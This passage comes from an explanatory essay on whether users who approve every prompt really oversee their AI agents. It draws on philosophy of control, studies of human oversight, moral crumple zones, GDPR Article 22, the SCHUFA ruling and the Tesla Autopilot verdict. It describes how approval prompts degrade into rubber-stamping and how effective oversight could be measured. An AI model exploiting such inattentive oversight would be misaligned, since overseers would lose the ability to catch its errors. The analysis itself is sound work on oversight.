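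With that change, the argument applies only to people who neither watch nor set limits of their own, which is probably still a large group. When Yan made people write rules for an agent in advance, they mostly chose to be asked later.

### What a power can do while nobody uses it

Even a user who has no control over individual actions may have good reason to keep her right to override the agent. Suppose her agent misreads a contract and overpays a supplier by €300 a month, and she finds out after four months. She has lost €1,200, but she can stop the overpayments by taking away the agent's access. If she couldn't, they would cost her another €3,600 every year.

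She can also use what she learns from the failure, for example by making the agent hold every payment to a new account. The company also has a reason to fix faults, because customers can leave. An inattentive customer benefits when more careful ones complain about a fault that affects them all. Their complaints won't help her against a forgery aimed only at her firm.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to value the right even if the agent never makes a mistake. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices as he pleases, even if he never does. The slave of a kind master may do whatever he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. Similarly, if an owner couldn't remove her agent, the company that runs it could raise its fees or loosen the agent's limits, and she would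 have to accept the change. Her right to remove the agent improves her position even if she never uses it.

Pettit, however, holds that a power must force the stronger party to take her interests into account. A company that knows from its records that she approves everything has little to fear from her. Her right constrains it only if it believes that she, or enough customers like her, might leave.

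### Delegating as a way of controlling

Handing over a task can be a way of controlling it. A manager who hires a bookkeeper doesn't check every payment, but she still controls her firm because she chose him, told him what to pay, looks at the accounts each quarter and can dismiss him. Someone who puts money into a trust may give up more control, since she often can't direct the trustee's daily decisions. But the law requires him to act in the beneficiaries' interests and to account for what he does, and a court can remove him.

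The user of an AI agent has less protection than someone who relies on a bookkeeper or a trustee. A bookkeeper who sees a strange account number has reason to question it because he could lose his job, and a trustee who breaches his duties may have to repay the loss himself. An agent has no job or money to lose, so these pressures work only if they fall on the company that supplies it.

The comparison also assumes that someone decided to delegate. The manager did, but the owner read prompts less carefully over the months without ever deciding to stop. A programmer whose sessions start in auto mode because the default changed hasn't decided either, unless she noticed the change and chose to keep it.

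Even a deliberate decision may give less control than it seems to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the result will be random, so she has to answer for it, but she controls only whether to toss the coin, not how it lands. Similarly, a user who knowingly hands her payments to an unpredictable agent may be responsible for what it does without controlling it. Delegation gives her control only to the extent that she has good grounds for expecting the agent to do what she would want.

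These defences of the unused right fail in some common situations, such as when the user never finds out about a mistake. The owner learned of the forged payment because the real supplier asked for its money. If her agent had instead kept renewing a €20 subscription that nobody used, she might never have had a reason to withdraw its access, complain or write a rule.

Leaving can also be too expensive. After two years, the agent may hold the only complete record of what she has paid and to whom. If moving to another system would cost her €3,000 in lost work, she is better off staying and losing €50 a month for up to five years. A company that knows this has little reason to fix the fault.

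And when harm is permanent, as with a leaked diagnosis, removing the agent can only prevent a repeat.

### Would the agent have acted differently?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account of control for the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Their account proposes two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

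A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them. To test this, we have to consider what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. One example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work, but it was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

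The invoice agent may have had the same kind of fault. The owner wanted it to pay what she owed, but perhaps it paid any invoice with a regular supplier's name and a plausible amount. If so, the agent was outside her control from its first day. Its two hundred correct payments could not have revealed this because those invoices were all genuine, but a forged invoice sent as a test could have.

Tracking doesn't require anyone to watch, so an agent could meet the condition even if its user approves everything, as long as it reliably does what she has reason to want. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow the reasons to be those of designers, lawmakers or others. When a programmer keeps Claude Code's default settings, its automated reviewer mainly applies Anthropic's judgment of what is dangerous. Such a system may be under meaningful human control without being under its user's control.

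The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. It isn't enough for two people to understand one of these things each. In the paper's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the whole condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

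The same gap could open between an agent's developer and its user. Suppose the developer knows that the agent never compares bank details with earlier payments, but regards each approval as the user's decision. The user agrees that the decision is hers, but believes the agent has made the comparison. If she read it, a clear notice beside the payment, such as "bank details not checked", would help close the gap.

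People can also be responsible for a failure because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. A user who switches off every prompt before a risky job, knowing what could happen, is similarly responsible. The comparison is less fair to someone who gradually began approving everything, because users don't understand how much they miss as well as drivers understand that drink impairs them. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, were overconfident.

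Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect people to check a system before relying on it. Before takeoff, a pilot should check, or have others check, whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. Designers have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult. An owner who connects an agent to her bank account should therefore find out how to disconnect it, and the developer should make the method easy to find. Claude Cowork fell short of that standard when Michael and Roesner tested it, because they found no way within the app to revoke an old session's permissions.

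### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the person who oversees the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they call an overseer effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The last column applies them to a user who approves everything:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | A user who approves everything |
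|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action available to her that would make a relevant difference | She has it at a prompt, but not once an email has gone |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, including what to do about a risk | The facts may be on her screen, but she doesn't take them in |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course and follow it through, including keeping her attention on the task | Doubtful after months of harmless prompts |
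| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce risk, with proper regard for other interests | Mixed, since she doesn't want to lose money but does want the prompt to go away |

The causal power requirement excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An approval prompt normally meets it, because refusing approval stops the action.

Self-control is the hardest condition to apply. Sterz and colleagues describe someone whose job overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person couldn't help letting her mind wander, and they conclude that her oversight would be ineffective. The owner could have put down her phone and read that one prompt, so she seems to have had self-control then. But few people could read two hundred harmless prompts with the same care. The whole series is the better basis for judging the design, because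 a developer can predict that a user will miss some prompts, even without knowing which ones.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. They summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If an agent sends more prompts than anyone could attend to, its user is neither an effective overseer nor responsible for the prompts she misses. A company therefore can't consistently call inattention inevitable when it promotes an automated reviewer and then blame the customer for it when she loses money. It could still reply that she was responsible for an earlier choice, such as allowing all payments without a limit.

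Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee an effective override. An airport screener can have the power, knowledge, attention and motivation she needs and still miss a knife in a crowded bag. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much a given situation requires. A company could set a low standard and claim to meet their definition, so a regulator who adopted it would also need to measure how many harmful actions people catch.

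*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds ideas from job design research to the four conditions, and suggests that motivating, satisfying work could give overseers more suitable intentions. That may well help people whose job is to oversee a system. But the owner bought her agent to avoid this work, so making the work more satisfying would not give her what she wanted.

### The nearest person takes the blame

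A formal right to override a system may do more for the company than for people who can't oversee the system properly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, which protects the technology.

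One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. French investigators cited a combination of causes, including the crew's training and the feedback they received from the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots and gave less prominence to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

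Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it hands over on time and the pilot then fails, only the pilot is considered to have failed. A company could similarly argue that an AI agent worked as designed because it asked the user before paying.

Sometimes the machine or its maker is blamed instead of the operator. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses. Its screen showed technicians an error that suggested it hadn't delivered the dose, so they gave another. News reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that inquiries had already faulted the manufacturer when the public heard of the accidents, and that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients' pain.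 Her comparison suggests that an agent's user is most likely to be blamed when the evidence was on the user's screen, as it was for the owner.

Some operators may deserve blame, such as the Uber operator in Tempe who was streaming a television show, but this doesn't excuse the company, which had removed other protections. Elish notes that within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was likely not at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the operator. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, which fits this case better than blaming only one.

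Elish studied a few well-known accidents and how people in the United States perceived them, so her cases can't show how often operators take undeserved blame or whether courts would blame the same people the newspapers did.

People who lack a real choice may not feel responsible, even if others hold them responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants with a meaningful choice. Blaming such people after a loss may therefore do little to make them more careful.

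### Oversight as an excuse for bad systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies and proposals on how officials should oversee algorithms, such as those that give judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. Worse, he argues, the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because a human appears to be there to catch the errors.

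Police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man after their facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The system's suppliers blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". But the chief had himself said that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

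He would rely on oversight of institutions rather than on individual overseers. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

Green's argument is open to reasonable objections. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch automated systems' errors, and they describe the overall evidence as mixed. Green himself says how much human oversight could improve is an open empirical question, and he names cognitive forcing as a promising method. He also mainly studied government decisions about people who can't take their case to a different government. The owner, by contrast, chose her agent and can replace it, and a public vote on how she pays her invoices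 would make little sense.

His demand for evidence carries over to private agents much better. A company that presents approval prompts as a safeguard could publish the share of planted harmful actions that its customers catch. If the share is one in seven, the company should state that figure beside its claim that the user remains in control.

### Who should bear the loss?

Blame also has a practical purpose, because whoever has to pay for a failure has a reason to prevent the next one. Suppose one customer in a hundred loses €8,400 to a forged invoice each year, an average of €84 per customer, and that reading every prompt properly takes ten minutes a week. At €60 an hour, the reading would cost each customer €520 a year, so no sensible customer would do it. Suppose also that the developer could stop half the frauds by making its agent compare bank details with earlier payments. This would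 cost €10 per customer a year and prevent €42 in losses.

If customers bear the whole loss, the developer pays the €10 and gets none of the €42, apart from any business it wins by being safer. If the developer bears the loss, it has a direct reason to add the comparison. In this example, the developer should bear most of the loss because it can prevent fraud far more cheaply than customers can.

The usual objection is that customers who can't lose anything will become careless. They could still bear part of the loss, say the first €500, as with many insurance policies. Fear of blame can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable may make an overseer more attentive, but that having to report every override may discourage her from overriding the system when she can't easily explain her doubts.

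### How regulators test for a real human decision

Data protection law has faced this problem for years. Article 22 of the GDPR limits solely automated decisions, and an organisation could try to avoid those limits by paying someone to click "approve". Green reports that European data protection authorities in 2018, and the UK regulator in 2020, warned that a decision should count as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often.

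That test catches rubber-stamping, but it also flags good systems, since even a perfect reviewer would nearly always agree with an accurate algorithm. A careless reviewer could pass it by rejecting every tenth recommendation at random. Planting a few known errors among the cases would show more directly whether the reviewer was paying attention.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with more permissive rules that rely on safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge.

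Organisations still have to know whether a human was really involved. The ICO published draft guidance on that question on 31 March 2026 (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The legal publisher Chambers summarises the regulator's position in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*: the person must be actively and genuinely involved, be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority to change the outcome.

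The second and third requirements correspond to causal power, which an organisation can easily put in a job description. "Active and genuine" concerns what the reviewer does, and organisations often fail there. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO examined recruitment at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

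### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice considered a different way around Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court called OQ. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA explained only in broad terms how it calculated scores and withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

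The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer whose score was too low. The Court of Justice reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies get around the law. It would also leave applicants without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

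The Court looked past the formal decision-maker to whatever largely determined the result. By the same reasoning, if a user approves nearly everything her agent proposes, the agent's proposals are the real decisions. That description is fair, but the judgment's legal effect is narrower. The case involved three separate parties and a decision that seriously affected one of them. The Court did not say how often a human must disagree, and it gave no rights to users who approve an agent's actions on their own behalf.

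Other people could nevertheless invoke Article 22 against the owner. Suppose she asks an agent to rank job applicants and rejects the low-ranked ones without opening their files. They could argue that no human had really decided. Her habit of approving everything, which cost her money when she paid invoices, would put other people's rights at risk, and she would have to answer for it.

### A jury divides the blame

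A US case shows that a court can hold a company partly responsible even when the driver was plainly not paying attention. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

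In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Jenkins's *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

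Tesla has appealed the verdict to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business group, and other organisations filed a brief in July supporting Tesla. They argue that the verdict would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. On the figures above, that cut would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

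The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee had looked away from the road. If the verdict stands, it will be a counterexample to the idea that the nearest person takes all the blame. But one verdict is limited evidence of what other juries would do, and the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. A user who loses her own money after approving an agent's payment has a weaker claim, because the company can point to her approval.

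Neither SCHUFA nor the Tesla case settles who should bear that kind of loss. EU payment law generally makes a bank refund a transfer that its customer didn't authorise, but that is little help to an owner who clicked "allow". A more useful rule, in an EU regulation on instant payments, has since October 2025 required banks in the euro area to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a customer authorises a transfer in euros. If they don't match, the bank must warn her, and if she goes ahead anyway, she may lose her claim to a refund. When an agent handles the payment, the warning protects her only if the agent passes it on and she reads it.
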